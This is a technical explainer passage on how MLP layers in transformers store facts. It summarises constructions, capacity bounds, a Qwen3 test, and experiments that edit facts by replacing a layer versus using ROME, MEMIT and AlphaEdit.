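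Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, in *Our In-House Recipe for Juicy, Fact-Stuffed MLPs*, explain the third step with inputs that have a 1 in one coordinate, a −1 in another and zeros elsewhere. Suppose there are three coordinates, and the code number should be 5 for the input (1, −1, 0) and 7 for (1, 0, −1). Neuron 1's gate reads the first coordinate through a ReLU, and its up vector is (0, −5, −7). Its gate reading is 1 for both inputs, and its up readings are 5 and 7, so their products are the required code numbers. The other two neurons have gate readings of 0 for both inputs, so they add nothing. With 1,000 coordinates, there are 999,000 such inputs and 1,000 neurons per code number, so each neuron supplies that number for 999 facts.

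With random gates, the sharing goes further. Each neuron helps set one code number for a large fraction of the facts. The equations determine all the up vectors for that number together, so changing one fact can change all of those vectors.

Dugan and colleagues prove that, for nearly all input vectors, the layer can store any set of facts using a number of parameters proportional to F log F / ρ². The quantity ρ, which they call decodability, measures how easily an output can single out one answer vector. Suppose three answer vectors lie on a line, at 1, 2 and 3. An output can favour only the answer at 1 or the answer at 3, depending on its direction, so no MLP can select the answer at 2. In their experiments, ρ explained more than 97% of the variation in the size of layer needed, both for constructed layers and for layers trained by gradient descent.

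For well-spread answers, this matches the minimum number of parameters, but not the minimum number of bits. With random vectors, the precision of each parameter has to grow with log F, so the total number of bits exceeds the minimum by about a factor of log F.

### Random questions and summed answers

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler recipe. They choose both the gate and the up vector of every neuron at random and multiply the two readings, with no Swish. If hᵣ(xᵢ) is neuron r's activation on the input of fact i, and aᵢ is the right answer vector, they set the neuron's value to

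vᵣ = Σᵢ hᵣ(xᵢ) aᵢ

apart from a constant factor. The neuron's value therefore contains the answer to every fact, weighted by how strongly the neuron happens to respond to that fact's input. Memories that add up pairs in this way are called Hebbian, after the psychologist Donald Hebb.

Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Suppose the first neuron's activations are 0.8 for Jordan, −1.1 for Ireland and 0.3 for gold, and the second's are −0.9, −0.7 and 0.5. If the three answer vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, the recipe gives these results:

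| | "basketball" | "Dublin" | "Au" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value of neuron 1 | 0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 |
| Value of neuron 2 | −0.9 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Output for Jordan | 1.45 | −0.25 | −0.21 |
| Output for Ireland | −0.25 | 1.70 | −0.68 |
| Output for gold | −0.21 | −0.68 | 0.34 |
| Output for Ireland without neuron 1 | 0.63 | 0.49 | −0.35 |
| Output for gold without neuron 2 | 0.24 | −0.33 | 0.09 |

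The layer gives the correct output for all three. For Jordan, each neuron multiplies its value by its own activation, so "basketball" gets 0.8² + 0.9², which can only be positive. The wrong answers get sums of products of unrelated activations, and these products tend to cancel.

Removing neuron 1 makes the layer output "basketball" for Ireland and leaves the other two answers right. Removing neuron 2 makes only the answer for gold wrong. Each neuron has a random key and contains all three answers, but an ablation experiment would suggest that neuron 1 stores Ireland's capital and neuron 2 stores the symbol for gold.

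With n neurons and random vectors, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right answer's lead over any wrong one is, after scaling, at least

1 − C √(F log F / (nd))

where C is a constant. The 1 comes from the right answer, and the second term is the worst interference from all the other facts. The lead stays positive if nd, and so the number of parameters, grows in proportion to F log F.

If the input or answer vectors crowd together, they interfere more, and the number of parameters needed grows with the square of that interference. To test realistic vectors, the researchers recorded the inputs and outputs of a middle MLP layer in the language model Qwen3-0.6B on Wikipedia text. They then constructed new layers that stored up to 16,384 of these pairs, and the size needed still grew roughly as F log F. This shows that the construction works with a real model's vectors, but not that Qwen's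 own layer works the same way.

The paper's title refers to a broader theorem that any MLP layer is a Hebbian memory once one corrects for neurons that tend to be active together. In the proof, the stored facts are a large enough set of inputs, each paired with whatever the layer outputs for it. The theorem holds even for random weights, as does the sum over keys and values, so it doesn't show what training has stored.

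### Using the layer inside a transformer

In a transformer, attention supplies the MLP's input vector, usually with a slight error. Garcia and colleagues found that a layer could store every fact when tested with exact inputs and still give wrong answers inside a transformer, unless the right answer scored well above the others. They guarantee correct recall if the error in the input stays below about √(d / (F log F)). For a million facts (F) at d = 1,000, that is less than 1% of the input's length, ignoring constant factors. The layer with one neuron per fact is larger, but it tolerates an error of 20% in any direction.

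Both Stanford papers test recall with sequences that contain one meaningful token among junk tokens, and the transformer must give that token's answer at the end. Dugan and colleagues got one-layer transformers to do this with over 99% accuracy, but they had to remove the residual connections and freeze parts of the attention layer because attention could otherwise have stored the facts. They checked for this by replacing the MLP layer with one that stored different answers and seeing whether the transformer gave the new ones.

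Garcia and colleagues also found, in a looser test without the replacement, that the transformer stored two to eight times as many facts with the same MLP size, probably because the attention weights held some of them. Facts may therefore be stored outside the MLP layer whenever the design allows it.

There is a trade-off between how many facts an MLP can store and how well a transformer can use them. Dugan and colleagues fit more facts into a layer by first spreading its answer vectors apart, but small changes in the input then changed the output more, and transformers retrieved fewer of the stored facts.

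### Editing facts by replacing the layer

If a transformer gets its facts only from its MLP layer, one can edit those facts by replacing the whole layer. Garcia and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer that had learned who wrote each of 16,384 books. Its MLP layer, which they trained by gradient descent, had 512 neurons, or one for every 32 facts. They assigned new authors to 1,638 of the books, trained a new layer on the complete revised list and put it in place of the old one. They compared this replacement with ROME and two later methods that adjust the existing weights.

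| Method | New answers right | Other facts still right | Overall score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replacing the layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The overall score also counts reworded questions. Perplexity on words other than the authors' names rose by 2% after the replacement and more than doubled after ROME's edits.

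The comparison heavily favours replacement, because the new layer relearns all 16,384 facts, including the 90% that don't change. Nobody has a complete list of the facts stored in a pretrained language model, and its MLP layers also do much more than store facts. The other methods did much better on a constructed layer with 1,024 neurons, where the best of them scored 0.847 and replacement scored above 0.98.

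### From constructed layers to trained ones

No neuron in either Stanford construction corresponds to a single fact. In Dugan and colleagues' construction, each neuron helps set one number in the codes of many answers, while in Garcia and colleagues' construction, neurons respond to random mixtures of inputs and write a mixture of all the answers. The layers still store every fact correctly, so they fit the layer-level reading but not the neuron-level one.

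A construction can't show that training finds the same solution. Garcia and colleagues' best version, which fits its weights to the data, still needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent, so training must find a more compact solution. Similar growth with F log F isn't good evidence of a shared mechanism either, because the two Stanford constructions achieve it with quite different weights. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, by Garcia, Liu and colleagues, lists as an open question how pretrained language models store facts.

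The capacity argument is also compatible with some neurons being dedicated to single facts. These fact sets pair inputs with answers at random and weight every fact equally, whereas a language model's training data contains some facts millions of times and others once. If GPT-3 used one neuron for each of 47,000 common facts, 99% of its neurons would still be available for the other facts to share.
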